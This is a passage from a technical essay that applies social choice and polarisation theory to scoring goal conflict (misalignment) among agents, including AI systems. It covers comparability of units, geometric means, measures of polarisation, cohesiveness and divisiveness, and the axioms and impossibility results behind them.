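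Averaging conflicts requires comparable units, whereas taking the maximum requires only comparable levels. A power mean, such as the one that squares each conflict before averaging, requires a common unit and a fixed zero. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once we allow any comparison between people, the maximum's apparent advantage of needing less data is illusory.

A scale with a common unit and a common zero point still excludes many reasonable attitudes to inequality if both are arbitrary. In an example from Roberts, suppose that well-being of (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14). The scale permits doubling every number and subtracting 10, which leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (6, 18), so these must also be equally good. A rule therefore cannot tolerate small inequalities while objecting more strongly to large ones. For misalignment, this would rule out the view that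 small differences in loss hardly matter but ruinous ones do.

### The geometric mean and its zero

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) studies averages over kinds of pollution instead of people. It calls an index meaningful if changing the units of the variables never changes how the index ranks environmental situations. By this standard, most arithmetic means in common use are not meaningful. If the variables are strictly positive and measured on ratio scales, each with its own unit, the requirement leads to geometric means.

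The argument for two agents also works for issues, with multiplication in place of addition. Suppose a score counted (0.2, 0.8) as worse than (0.4, 0.4). Doubling the first issue's numbers and halving the second's must preserve this ranking, so (0.4, 0.4) is worse than (0.8, 0.2). But equal treatment of issues makes (0.8, 0.2) exactly as bad as (0.2, 0.8), which is a contradiction. Cases with equal products must therefore tie, just as cases with equal sums did before.

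Strictly positive data are easy to find for pollution but not for misalignment, because many issues involve no conflict. In the family with the voice assistant, music scores 0.23 and the kitchen timer scores 0, so the geometric mean over issues is 0. An analyst using the geometric mean could therefore hide any conflict by adding one undisputed issue. In this example, adding the timer only halves the arithmetic mean.

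No other continuous score avoids this if it treats issues equally and its ranking doesn't depend on their units. Such a score must give losses of *x* and 0.9 on two issues the same value as a loss of √(0.9*x*) on each. As *x* approaches 0, so does √(0.9*x*). By continuity, a loss of 0.9 on one issue and none on the other must then score the same as no loss on either.

One could add a small constant to every loss before taking the geometric mean, but then the constant can determine the ranking. For losses of (0, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), adding 0.01 to each number gives geometric means of 0.10 and 0.11, while adding 0.1 gives 0.32 and 0.20, which reverses the ranking. Leaving out the zeros instead violates monotonicity, because a new conflict can lower the score. If a conflict of 0.01 arose over the timer, the family's score would fall from 0.23 to 0.05.

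The geometric mean also has the drawback of giving uneven conflicts a lower misalignment score than even conflicts with the same arithmetic mean. Conflicts of 0.1 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for two conflicts of 0.5. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list the geometric mean's penalty for inequality between components as an advantage, and mention the Human Development Index as an example of a switch from arithmetic to geometric averaging. A lower score is a penalty in an index of something good, such as development, but a reward in an index of misalignment. Taking the geometric mean of alignment, defined as one minus conflict, would penalise unevenness, but the ranking would again depend on units because rescaling conflict does not simply rescale alignment.

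It therefore seems better to keep an arithmetic or power mean for misalignment and to look for a common unit. Welsch describes how this works when there is a scientific exchange rate. A ton of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about ten times as much as a ton of nitrogen, so we can convert one into the other and add them up. We could do the same with misalignment if every loss from conflict were financial, but there is no scientific exchange rate between privacy and convenience.

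### When one agent's 0.8 equals another's

Kierans and colleagues treat conflict values as probabilities. A probability has no unit to change, so on this reading a value of 0.8 has the same interpretation for every pair of agents and every issue, and arithmetic means are meaningful.

But the number still depends on which event the probability describes. Suppose the customer's and the retailer's goals clash on 10% of grocery purchases and 50% of purchases of household goods, and the customer buys groceries 20 times a month but household goods only once. The conflict values per purchase are 0.1 and 0.5, but if clashes are independent, the chance of at least one clash in a month is 0.88 for groceries and 0.50 for household goods. The ranking of the two issues reverses, much as it might after a change of units. Specifying the event in the same way for every issue can make the values comparable,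 but they then measure how often goals clash, not how much harm a clash does.

The stakes are supposed to add that information, but reading conflict values as probabilities doesn't make stakes comparable between agents. Kierans and colleagues define 0 as the least an agent can care about an issue and 1 as the most. This fixes the ends of each agent's scale but doesn't settle whether the most a customer can care equals the most a recommender system can "care".

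With two agents, this hardly matters for rankings, because halving all of one agent's stakes multiplies every score by √½ and so keeps versions of an AI system in the same order. With three agents, the order can change. Suppose the retailer in the shopping case can either reduce the conflict between the customer and the recommender system over household goods from 0.9 to 0.4, or eliminate its own conflict with the customer.

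| Household goods score | Recommender's stake of 1 | Recommender's stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer–recommender conflict falls to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Customer–retailer conflict falls to 0 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Changing the recommender system gives the lower score if its stake is 1, but changing the retailer's policy gives the lower score if that stake is 0.5. The customer's interests and the system's behaviour are the same in both columns.

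A single analyst could make stakes comparable by judging all agents by the same standard. D'Aspremont and Gevers interpret their numbers this way, as a planner's assessment of each agent's well-being. The score then depends on the analyst's judgement of how much each issue matters to each agent. Surveying the agents avoids this, but two people who care equally about an issue may report different numbers, such as 0.8 and 0.5.

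Money is another possible standard. Roberts describes measuring a person's well-being by the income that would make them as well off in some fixed situation as they are now. This gives comparable numbers, but it assumes that people with the same income in that situation are equally well off. It also gives no obvious number for an AI system that has no income and may have no well-being.

Rough comparisons may still be enough to rank some options. Roberts cites Sen's example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' total loss. We can accept this without knowing anyone's exact unit. Sen proposed setting limits on how much people's units may differ, and ranking two options only if every combination of units within the limits gives the same order.

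Among the three versions of the voice assistant, B is less misaligned than A as long as no family member's unit is worth four or more times another's. In equal units, the parent's gain from B is four times the other two's combined loss. But B's advantage over C can disappear if the grandparent's unit is worth only 1.75 times the others'. Someone who allows for units that differ by up to a factor of two can therefore rule out A but cannot choose between B and C.

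### Keeping the scale as information

A change in welfare numbers can mean that people are worse off or just that the units are different. Morreau and Weymark argue that the usual social choice framework cannot distinguish the two, because it uses the numbers without recording what they mean (*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, 2016).

They illustrate this with two people and two options, *x* and *y*. The people's well-being is (40, 70) with *x* and (50, 50) with *y*, and 25 is the minimum that society considers acceptable. The rule compares sums if everyone reaches the minimum with both options, and otherwise gives priority to the worst-off person. Since everyone reaches 25 with both options, the rule ranks *x* above *y*, because its sum is 110 rather than 100.

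Suppose everyone's well-being halves, to (20, 35) with *x* and (25, 25) with *y*. One person falls below the minimum with *x*, so the rule prefers *y*. If the unit also halves, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). People are still worse off than at the start, and the minimum in the new unit is 50, so the rule should still prefer *y*. But the usual independence axiom requires the same numbers to give the same ranking, so the usual framework excludes this rule.

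Morreau and Weymark's solution is to include each person's scale, with an explanation of its numbers, in the input. Independence then applies only when the scales are the same. A change of units must still leave the ranking unchanged when we translate the numbers and the scale together. For one set of scales, we can choose any ranking rule that satisfies the other axioms, and the translation determines the rankings for every other set. Even ordinal scales without comparable levels no longer force a dictatorship. This does not contradict Arrow, because his framework leaves out what the numbers mean.

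This supports scores with a threshold, such as the one that counts conflicts above 0.5 by number and smaller ones by share. The threshold has a meaning beyond the number if 0.5 marks the point at which an agent suffers a loss it cannot recover from. Converting the scale to run from 0 to 10 means moving the threshold to 5. If every conflict doubles in severity, however, the threshold does not change and more conflicts cross it. The score should therefore come with descriptions of what several values mean on each issue, such as 0.1 for a minor annoyance and 0.9 for the loss of someone's savings.

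Such descriptions help only if people understand them in the same way. Morreau and Weymark assume that whoever uses their framework has already settled on an interpretation of well-being. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who study grading by wine judges and other panels, think that people who grade together gradually come to share an understanding of the grades. Morreau and Weymark find this plausible but hard to make precise. People who rate the same conflicts for long enough might come to agree on what 0.8 means, but it is much less clear how to check whether an AI system's 0.8 means the same.

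## Fragmented groups and polarised groups

Suppose two cities each have a vacant site. In the first, half the residents want a park there and half want a car park. In the second, the residents split equally over ten different uses. Even if everyone's conflict values and stakes are on the same scale, people may disagree about which city is more misaligned, because it is harder to find a plan that most residents will accept in the second city, but a feud is more of a worry in the first.

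### Two camps or ten

Call the agents who share a goal a camp, and let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the shares of the population in *k* camps. Suppose all the goals are mutually exclusive and all stakes are 1. In a large population, two randomly drawn agents belong to the same camp with probability $\sum s_i^2$, so the pairwise conflict score for the issue is

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i^2.$$

For *k* equal camps, the score is 1 − *k*(1/*k*²) = (*k* − 1)/*k*, which gives 0.5 for two camps and 0.9 for ten. This is the highest score possible with *k* camps, because the sum of the squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal. Kierans and colleagues state the same upper bound.

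A simple measure of polarisation multiplies the square of each camp's share by the share of everyone else:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i^2(1-s_i).$$

This is the probability that, of three randomly drawn agents, the first two share a goal and the third has a different one. For *k* equal camps it is (*k* − 1)/*k*², which gives 0.25 for two camps and 0.09 for ten. Two equal camps score higher than any other division. Each term is $s_i$ times $s_i(1-s_i)$, and the second factor is at most 1/4, which it reaches only if the camp has half the population. Since the shares add up to 1, the total is also at most 1/4.

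| Division of the population | Pairwise conflict score | Polarisation measure |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Ten camps of 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 camps of 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With two goals, the polarisation measure simplifies to *s*(1 − *s*), which is half the pairwise conflict score. The two measures can therefore rank populations differently only if there are at least three goals.

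### Why no score can do both

Each measure meets a demand that seems reasonable on its own:

- If a camp splits into two camps in total conflict with each other, and no other conflict changes, the score does not fall.
- Two equal camps score higher than ten equal camps.

No score satisfies both demands. Suppose 100 agents start in two camps of 50, and groups of ten split off until there are ten camps. Under the first demand, no split lowers the score, so the ten camps must score at least as high as the two, but under the second they must score lower.

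The first demand follows from monotonicity in conflict, because splitting a camp only raises conflict values between its former members. A score that detects polarisation therefore cannot be monotonic. The usual reason for giving up monotonicity is that a camp becomes a weaker opponent when its members come into conflict with each other.

Suppose half of all agents are copies of one AI system, and the other half are people split equally over 50 goals of their own. If the people then unite behind a single goal that still conflicts with the AI system's, the pairwise conflict score falls from about 0.75 to 0.50, while the polarisation measure rises from 0.13 to 0.25. The lower conflict score is correct, because the people now agree with each other, but a developer watching for organised opposition to the AI system would need the polarisation measure to detect it.

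The pairwise conflict score seems better for choosing one goal that an AI system should serve. If people are split into two equal camps, half of them conflict with the system whichever goal the developer chooses, and if they are split into ten equal camps, nine tenths do.

### Identification and alienation

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed the best-known theory of polarisation in 1994. Their groups have positions on a line, originally the logarithm of income. A person feels more antagonism towards someone further away (alienation), and more again if many others share the person's own position (identification). If group *i* has $n_i$ members at position $y_i$, total antagonism is

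$$K\sum_i\sum_j n_i^{1+\alpha}\,n_j\,|y_i-y_j|,$$

where *K* is a positive constant and α is above 0 and at most about 1.6. Each of the $n_i$ members of one group feels antagonism $n_i^{\alpha}|y_i-y_j|$ towards each of the $n_j$ members of another, which explains the exponent 1 + α.

Besides Condition H, under which enlarging two populations by the same factor preserves their order, Esteban and Ray imposed three axioms:

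- Merging: suppose there is one large group and, some distance away, two small groups of equal size close to each other. If the small groups are small and close enough, merging them at their midpoint raises polarisation.
- Moving apart: suppose a group stands between two others and is closer to the smaller of them. Moving it further towards the smaller one raises polarisation.
- Emptying the centre: suppose there are two equal groups and a third halfway between them. Moving equal numbers from the centre to each end raises polarisation.

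If α were 0, the formula would add up the distances between all pairs of people, as the pairwise conflict score does when conflict values are distances. This version fails the merging axiom. For example, if ten people are at 0, two at 0.8 and two at 0.9, the distances add up to 34.4. Merging the four people on the right at 0.85 lowers the total to 34.0, because the only change is that they no longer disagree with each other. With α = 1 and *K* = 1, the formula's value rises from 410 to 476.

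Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, worked out what each axiom contributes. Given a few basic assumptions about antagonism, Condition H alone forces antagonism to have the form $n^{\alpha}f(d)$, where *d* is distance and α is at least 0. The merging axiom then holds exactly when α is above 0, and the axiom about moving apart holds exactly when each further step in distance adds at least as much alienation as the one before. The last axiom limits which values of α can be combined with which *f*.

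Esteban and Ray concluded that only the formula in which alienation is proportional to distance satisfies their axioms. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that this depends on treating people as infinitely divisible, so that a group can be smaller than one person. When groups contain whole numbers of people, other functions of distance also satisfy the axioms. The merging axiom needed rewording for this case. A corrected version by Kawada and colleagues applies only if each small group is below some fraction of the large one, and with whole people, one could choose a fraction so small that no group qualifies and the axiom requires nothing.

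Separating the axioms helps in applying the theory to misalignment, where conflict values cannot exceed 1. Once two positions are mutually exclusive, moving them further apart cannot raise the conflict between them, so alienation levels off. This violates the axiom about moving apart but is compatible with the others. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) extended the theory to continuous income distributions in *Polarization* and again found a single class of measures that satisfies their axioms.

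These theorems place groups on a line, where no three points can all be equally far apart, so none of them covers the ten camps. But we can still apply the formula if we set every distance between camps to 1 and use shares of the population instead of numbers of people. With α = 1 it becomes the polarisation measure above, and with α = 0 it becomes the pairwise conflict score. In general, *k* equal camps score $k^{-\alpha}(1-1/k)$. Two camps score higher than ten if α is above about 0.37, and higher than any larger number of equal camps if α is above about 0.71. Which of the two cities scores higher therefore depends on α, and the formula does not settle which α is right.

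### The effort of reaching a consensus

Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, start from a different idea, that a population is polarised if it would take a lot of effort to bring everyone to the same position. Opinions lie between 0 and 1. If $n_x$ people hold opinion *x*, the measure is

$$\min_{y}\sum_x n_x^{\alpha}\,|x-y|^{\beta},$$

with α and β at least 1. In the simplest case, where both equal 1, suppose 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1. The cheapest meeting point is the median, 0.8. Getting everyone there takes 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 26 units of effort, compared with a maximum of 50 for 100 people who split evenly between the extremes.

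A higher α gives more weight to large groups, and a higher β gives disproportionately more weight to long moves. Aranda and colleagues prove that their measure satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms if α is above 1. If α equals 1, only the merging axiom fails.

The two measures can move in opposite directions when a central group breaks up. Aranda and colleagues add a property called central-split monotonicity, which requires polarisation to rise if equal numbers leave a central group for positions at equal distances on either side. Suppose a quarter of the population is at each extreme and half is at 0.5, and then a tenth of the population moves from 0.5 to 0.4 and another tenth to 0.6. On scales where two equal camps at the extremes score 1, Esteban and Ray's measure with α = 0.8 falls from 0.54 to 0.43, because the large central group has lost members. The effort measure with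 α = 2 and β = 1.15 rises from 0.250 to 0.256, because the central group was already at the meeting point and moving the people who left back there takes a little effort.

Yet the effort measure can also fall when conflict gets worse. Suppose 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75, with α = β = 2. If one person moves from 0.75 to 1, that person gets further from everyone else and all other distances stay the same, but the measure falls from 276.9 to 274.2. Aranda and colleagues calculate that it stays below its original value until more than 17 people have moved. If all 60 move, it rises to about 623.1. A score with this property could reward the start of a drift towards extremism.

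Effort can also be calculated for mutually exclusive goals, although the theorems do not cover them. Suppose everyone has to adopt one of the existing goals, and each switch takes 1 unit of effort. If groups are measured by shares rather than numbers, the effort with α = 1 is 0.5 for two equal camps and 0.9 for ten. With α = 2, it is 0.25 and 0.09. These are the same four values as before, so the two approaches give the same results for the two cities, although they differ for central groups on a line.

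Expert opinion somewhat supports measures that give large groups more weight. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima asked 60 polarisation researchers to rate 15 hypothetical distributions of opinion. Aranda and colleagues compared several measures with the resulting ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Their own measure with α = 2 and β = 1.15 and Esteban and Ray's with α = 0.8 both reached about 0.89. The effort measure with both parameters at 1 reached 0.77, and Esteban and Ray's with α = 1.6 only 0.52. But Aranda and colleagues chose their own measure's parameters by searching for the best fit to these same ratings, so its 0.89 probably overstates how well it matches expert opinion. The experts were also judging polarisation, which may not be what someone wants a misalignment score to measure.

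### Counting views or adding distances

Agents' goals may also take the form of rankings, for example of ten uses for a vacant site. Hashemi and Endriss distinguish three concepts of diversity for a group whose members each rank the same options:

- the number of different rankings in the group, minus one
- the total distance between members' rankings, where distance might be the number of pairs of options that two people order differently
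- the total distance from members' rankings to a compromise, such as the majority's view on each pair of options

The pairwise conflict score belongs with the total distances, except that it takes an average. The effort measure resembles the distance to a compromise.

Hashemi and Endriss state nine axioms for comparing the diversity of groups of the same size. Four are anonymity, equal treatment of options, the requirement that only unanimous groups get the lowest value, and the monotonicity condition under which diversity must not rise when one member adopts another's view. The other five are:

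- Support-invariance: only the set of rankings in the group matters, not how many people hold each.
- Strong discernibility: two groups tie only if renaming people and options turns one into the other.
- Nonlocality: every member could change the group's diversity by adopting some other ranking.
- Independence: adding a person with the same ranking to two groups, neither of which contained that ranking, does not change which group is more diverse.
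- Swap-monotonicity: suppose at least half the group prefers *x* to *y*, and everyone else ranks *y* directly above *x*. If those people all swap the two options, diversity does not rise.

They prove that support-invariance and strong discernibility cannot both hold if there are at least three options and more people than possible rankings. They prove this by counting levels of diversity. With three options there are six rankings, and therefore 63 sets of rankings that a group might contain, so a support-invariant measure can have at most 63 levels. But there are 792 ways to distribute seven people over six rankings. Renaming the options can make at most six of these equivalent, so strong discernibility requires at least 792/6 = 132 levels.

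Their characterisation shows how restrictive support-invariance is. Together with independence and the requirement that only unanimous groups get the lowest value, it forces us to order groups by how many different rankings they contain. A group with two rankings must be more diverse than a unanimous one. Adding a new ranking to both groups preserves that order, so three rankings are more diverse than two, and so on. At every step, support-invariance lets us ignore how many people hold each ranking.

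The result has a simple counterpart for mutually exclusive goals with stakes of 1. The pairwise conflict score then satisfies the other two axioms, because a newcomer with a new goal conflicts with everyone and so adds the same number of conflicts to any two groups of equal size. Support-invariance is therefore the only one of the three axioms that a count of goals satisfies and the score does not. There is as little reason to want it as to want the monotonicity condition, which also ignores how many people hold each view.

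Hashemi and Endriss's experiments also support adding distances. In a million random groups of 50 people who ranked five options, the number of distinct rankings took only 22 values, while the total of pairwise distances took 660. As that total rose, cycles in majority voting became more common and different voting rules picked the same winner less often.

### Measures of cohesiveness

Cohesiveness is the opposite of diversity. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, use four axioms to characterise a family of cohesiveness measures for groups whose members rank options without ties. Anonymity requires the measure to treat all people equally, and neutrality requires it to treat all options equally. Independence requires that when one person swaps two neighbouring options in their ranking, the effect on cohesiveness depends only on how everyone orders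 those two. Monotonicity requires such a swap to raise cohesiveness if it brings the person into line with the majority of the others and the group agrees on all other pairs.

The measures that satisfy these axioms depend only on majority margins. The margin *t* for a pair of options is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side. Cohesiveness is the average, over all pairs of options, of a function *a*(*t*) that rises with *t* and stays between 0 and 1. The function may vary with group size. Two equally large groups can therefore be compared by listing each group's margins from largest to smallest. If every margin in the first group's list is at least as large as the one in the same position in the second group's list, and at least one is larger, every measure gives the first group a higher score.

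Three further axioms narrow the family. Copying the whole group changes nothing, the measure reaches both 0 and 1, and each further person who joins the majority changes the gain from doing so by a constant amount. The function must then be

$$a(t)=ct+(1-c)t^2,$$

with *c* between 0 and 2, which is a simpler way of writing Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's formula.

With *c* = 0, cohesiveness is the pairwise conflict score reversed, so it falls as conflict rises. Two people drawn with replacement order a given pair of options differently with probability (1 − *t*²)/2. Averaging this probability over pairs of options gives the pairwise conflict score when each conflict value is the share of option pairs that two people order differently. With *c* = 1, cohesiveness is the average margin. A 75–25 split on one pair of options then counts as half as bad as an even split, compared with three quarters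 as bad when *c* = 0.

Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2017), in *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences*, reach nearly the same result by starting from polarisation. They require a score of 0 for unanimity and 1 when half the group ranks the options in exactly the reverse order of the other half. They also require that, when two groups whose majorities never disagree on any pair of options are merged, the new score is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by size. The only measures that satisfy these conditions add up the minority's share on each pair of options, with a fixed weight for each pair. If all the weights are equal, the result is one minus the average margin.

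### Three agents and three options

Measures of this kind cannot tell apart the following two groups, in which three people rank the options *x*, *y* and *z* from best to worst:

| Person | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| 2 | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x*, *z*, *y* |
| 3 | *y*, *z*, *x* | *y*, *x*, *z* |

The example is from the 2010 working-paper version of *Do we agree?* by Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, who argue that Group 2 is more cohesive. Without person 1, the two people left in Group 1 agree only that *y* is better than *z*, and the two left in Group 2 agree only that *x* is better than *z*. The pairs are the same except that *x* and *y* are swapped, so they should be equally cohesive. Person 1 likes *x* best, so adding this person to both pairs should make Group 2 more cohesive than Group 1.

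Suppose the distance between two people is the number of option pairs they rank differently. The distances are then 0, 2 and 2 in Group 1, and 1, 1 and 2 in Group 2, so the average is the same. No other distance gives the order that Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz want, as long as it treats all options alike and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

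Let *p* be the distance between two rankings that differ only by swapping the top two options, *q* the distance if they differ only by swapping the bottom two, and *r* the distance between *xyz* and *yzx*. The distances in Group 1 add up to 2*r*. In Group 2, persons 2 and 3 are also *r* apart, as swapping the names *x* and *y* shows, so the total is *p* + *q* + *r*. Swapping the top two options of *xyz* and then the bottom two gives *yzx*, so *r* is at most *p* + *q*. Group 2's total is then at least as large as Group 1's, so no average of distances can make Group 2 the more cohesive group.

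Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2016), in the published version of *Do we agree?*, conclude that averaging distances between individuals loses important information about the group as a whole. They instead propose a weighted average of majority margins, with more weight on options that beat many others. In both groups, the majority ranks *x* first, *y* second and *z* third. With example weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the pairs *xy*, *xz* and *yz*, cohesiveness would be 0.44 in Group 1 and 0.56 in Group 2.

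*Preference diversity orderings* (Karpov, 2016) extends the test to all ten types of group possible with three people and three options. Karpov combines twelve axioms to rank the ten types on seven levels, and finds that every earlier index violates this ranking. Karpov also proposes two new indices, one of which uses a geometric mean. To see how this might help, we can count the pairs of options on which each pair of people agrees. The counts are 3, 1 and 1 in Group 1, and 2, 2 and 1 in Group 2, so their geometric means are 1.44 and 1.59, which puts Group 2 ahead.

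This objection to the pairwise conflict score is modest, because conflict values need not obey the triangle inequality. If each conflict value is the square of the share of option pairs that two people order differently, Group 1 scores 0.30 and Group 2 scores 0.22, which is the order Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz would want. Stakes could also produce this order. If each pair of options is a separate issue and people care more about *x* against *z* than about *y* against *z*, Group 1 scores higher because its conflict falls on the more important issue. The objection holds if an analyst uses ordinary distances between rankings as conflict values and gives every pair of options equal weight.

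The intuition is also open to dispute. Group 1 has two people in perfect agreement and one outsider, while Group 2 has a person in the middle who is close to both of the others. Group 2 seems better placed to compromise, but a manager who needs two people to work together without friction would prefer Group 1. Several of Karpov's axioms also come from voting. For example, one counts a group as at least as diverse as another if its Borda winner gets fewer points. It is hard to see why a misalignment score should have this property.

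### Disagreements that pairs of options do not reveal

Data on pairs of options can also fail to distinguish a fragmented group from a polarised one. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank options *a*, *b* and *c*. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. In both populations, exactly half the people prefer any given option to any other, so a measure that uses only these percentages must give both the same value. Such measures include Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's 2012 family and the polarisation measure of Can and colleagues.

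The pairwise conflict score compares pairs of agents, not pairs of options, so whether it distinguishes fragmented groups from polarised ones depends on the conflict values. The next table assumes a large population with stakes of 1.

| Conflict value between two rankings | All six rankings | Two opposed halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if they differ at all | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Share of option pairs in a different order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
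| Square of that share | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The fragmented population can be more, equally or less misaligned than the polarised one, depending on the conflict values. An analyst can therefore give polarisation more weight without changing the formula, by assigning small disagreements much lower conflict values than large ones. This does not help with the ten uses of the vacant site if they are all mutually exclusive, because every conflict value is then 1.

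Collecting better data takes more effort. Ouaguenouni and colleagues classify measures by the largest set of options from which people must pick a favourite. Sets of three are enough to tell their two populations apart. When people choose from all three options, each option wins a third of the time in the first population, while *b* never wins in the second. Sets of three are also necessary and sufficient for calculating how much an option's rank varies between people, and for a measure of divisiveness that can be used to identify contentious proposals. But larger sets can always reveal more. For any set size, they construct two populations that look identical on all sets up to that size but differ on sets with one more option.

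Pairwise comparisons are enough if people's rankings are single-peaked along a known line, or if they follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each option has a fixed strength and people tend to rank stronger options higher. Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that the line is rarely known in practice. Someone who assumed the Plackett–Luce model would infer from the even percentages that all three options were equally strong, and so would mistake the two opposed halves for a population with all six rankings.

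## Identifying the most divisive issue

People often want a misalignment score to find out what divides a group. A developer planning a new assistant, for example, may care more about which features its users disagree on than about how much they disagree overall. Indices of diversity and polarisation describe a whole group and do not identify the issues that divide it. Much of the research on identifying these issues concerns online democracy platforms, where people compare policy proposals.

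### Proposals that split the voters

Before the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil, Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues ran websites where people compared proposals from the candidates' programmes, 120 in France and 67 in Brazil (*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, 2022). They wanted to distinguish proposals that end up in the middle of the overall ranking because everyone is lukewarm about them from those that end up there because some people love them and others hate them.

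This is easy if we know which groups to compare. A proposal to restore border controls by leaving the Schengen agreements won 65.2% of its comparisons among right-wing French participants and 26.9% among left-wing ones, a gap of 38.3 percentage points. To manage without such data, Navarrete and colleagues let the proposals themselves define the groups. To measure the divisiveness of a proposal *x*, they take another proposal *y* and split the participants into those who prefer *x* to *y* and those who prefer *y* to *x*. They then compare how well *x* scores in the two groups. With *m* proposals, the divisiveness of *x* is the average difference,

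$$D(x)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y\neq x}\left|s_{x\succ y}(x)-s_{y\succ x}(x)\right|,$$

where $s_{x\succ y}(x)$ is the score of *x* among people who prefer *x* to *y*. The score can be the share of comparisons that *x* wins, or its average number of Borda points, with one point for each proposal ranked below it.

The most divisive proposal in France was a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic, with an average difference of 53.6 percentage points, followed by a promise not to send French soldiers to Ukraine, with 53.2. The two proposals ranked 11th and 89th in popularity, respectively. The participants were volunteers, mostly male and left-leaning, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of French opinion.

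The divisiveness ranking also needs more data than the popularity ranking. In France, it needed about 300,000 preferences to get as close to its final version as the popularity ranking got with about 40,000. Removing a single proposal also changed the divisiveness ranking more. On a measure where 100% means no change, the French divisiveness ranking scored 33.9% and the popularity ranking 87.7%, although the most divisive proposal kept its place.

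### One dissenter or an even split

Because *D* compares averages and ignores group sizes, one person can make a proposal look extremely divisive. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten people and six proposals. Nine people rank proposal *b* first and one ranks it last, while five rank proposal *a* second and five rank it fifth. On a scale from 0 to 1, *b* scores 1 and *a* scores 0.49.

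Colley and colleagues also define a version that multiplies each difference by four times the product of the two groups' shares, so that even splits count for more. With this weighting, proposal *a* scores 0.41 and *b* scores 0.36. The pairwise conflict score is likewise higher for an even split between two goals than for a nine-to-one split.

Someone can manipulate the unweighted measure by adding fake participants. In simulations with 100 people and eight proposals, Colley and colleagues made the least divisive proposal the most divisive by adding about 35 invented rankings that alternately put it first and last.

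A simpler measure is rank variance, the average squared distance between a proposal's positions in people's rankings and its mean position. It takes group size into account. In an example with 15 proposals, Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare one that half the population ranks first and half ranks last with one that 5% rank first and 95% rank last. The rank variance is 49 for the even split and 9.31 for the uneven one, while *D* with Borda points is 14 for both.

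### Selecting instead of scoring

Endriss asks which properties any such method can have. His theorems are about functions that take everyone's strict ranking of the same proposals and return a non-empty set of them, interpreted as the most divisive. The set may contain several proposals if they tie.

Selecting the most divisive proposals is a less ambitious task than ranking or scoring proposals. Any ranking or numerical score of divisiveness also gives a selection, because we can pick the proposals with the highest rank or score. So if no selection function satisfies a list of axioms, no selection based on a ranking or score can satisfy them.

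Besides anonymity and equal treatment of proposals, Endriss considers these axioms:

- Position unanimity: if a proposal has the same position in everyone's ranking, it is not among the most divisive, unless all the rankings are identical.
- Clone consistency: two proposals are clones if they are next to each other in everyone's ranking. If the selection includes two proposals that are not clones of each other, it must also include all their clones.
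- Pareto efficiency: the selection never includes a proposal that everyone ranks below some other proposal.
- Uniform reinforcement: adding one copy of every possible ranking does not change the selection.

Pareto efficiency is suitable only for some purposes. If a group has to adopt one proposal, there is little reason to debate one that everybody likes less than another. But someone who thinks that divisiveness has nothing to do with popularity would want the selection to stay the same when every ranking is reversed. No function can meet both requirements, because if the group is one person who prefers *a* to *b*, Pareto efficiency requires selecting *a* before the reversal and *b* after it.

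Rank variance violates uniform reinforcement, even though this requirement looks very weak because the added rankings favour no proposal over any other. In Endriss's example, two people rank five proposals, one as *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the other as *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, *e*. We then add all 120 possible rankings.

| Proposal | Positions in the two rankings | Variance before | Variance after |
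|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2.01 |
| *c* and *d* | 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| *e* | 5 and 5 | 0 | 2.03 |

At first, the two people agree only on the position of *e*, which they both rank last, so its variance is 0. The new rankings bring every proposal's mean position close to 3. The two last places given to *e* are further from 3 than a first and a second place, so *e* becomes the most divisive proposal.

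Endriss considers this a clear reason to reject rank variance. He does not apply the example to the measure of Navarrete and colleagues, but that measure fails in the same way, since with Borda points *D* matches the variances in the table to two decimal places. The differences after the addition are small, and a platform with thousands of users may never encounter such a case. Still, a method whose result can be reversed by perfectly balanced noise needs some other justification.

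### Popular and divisive at once

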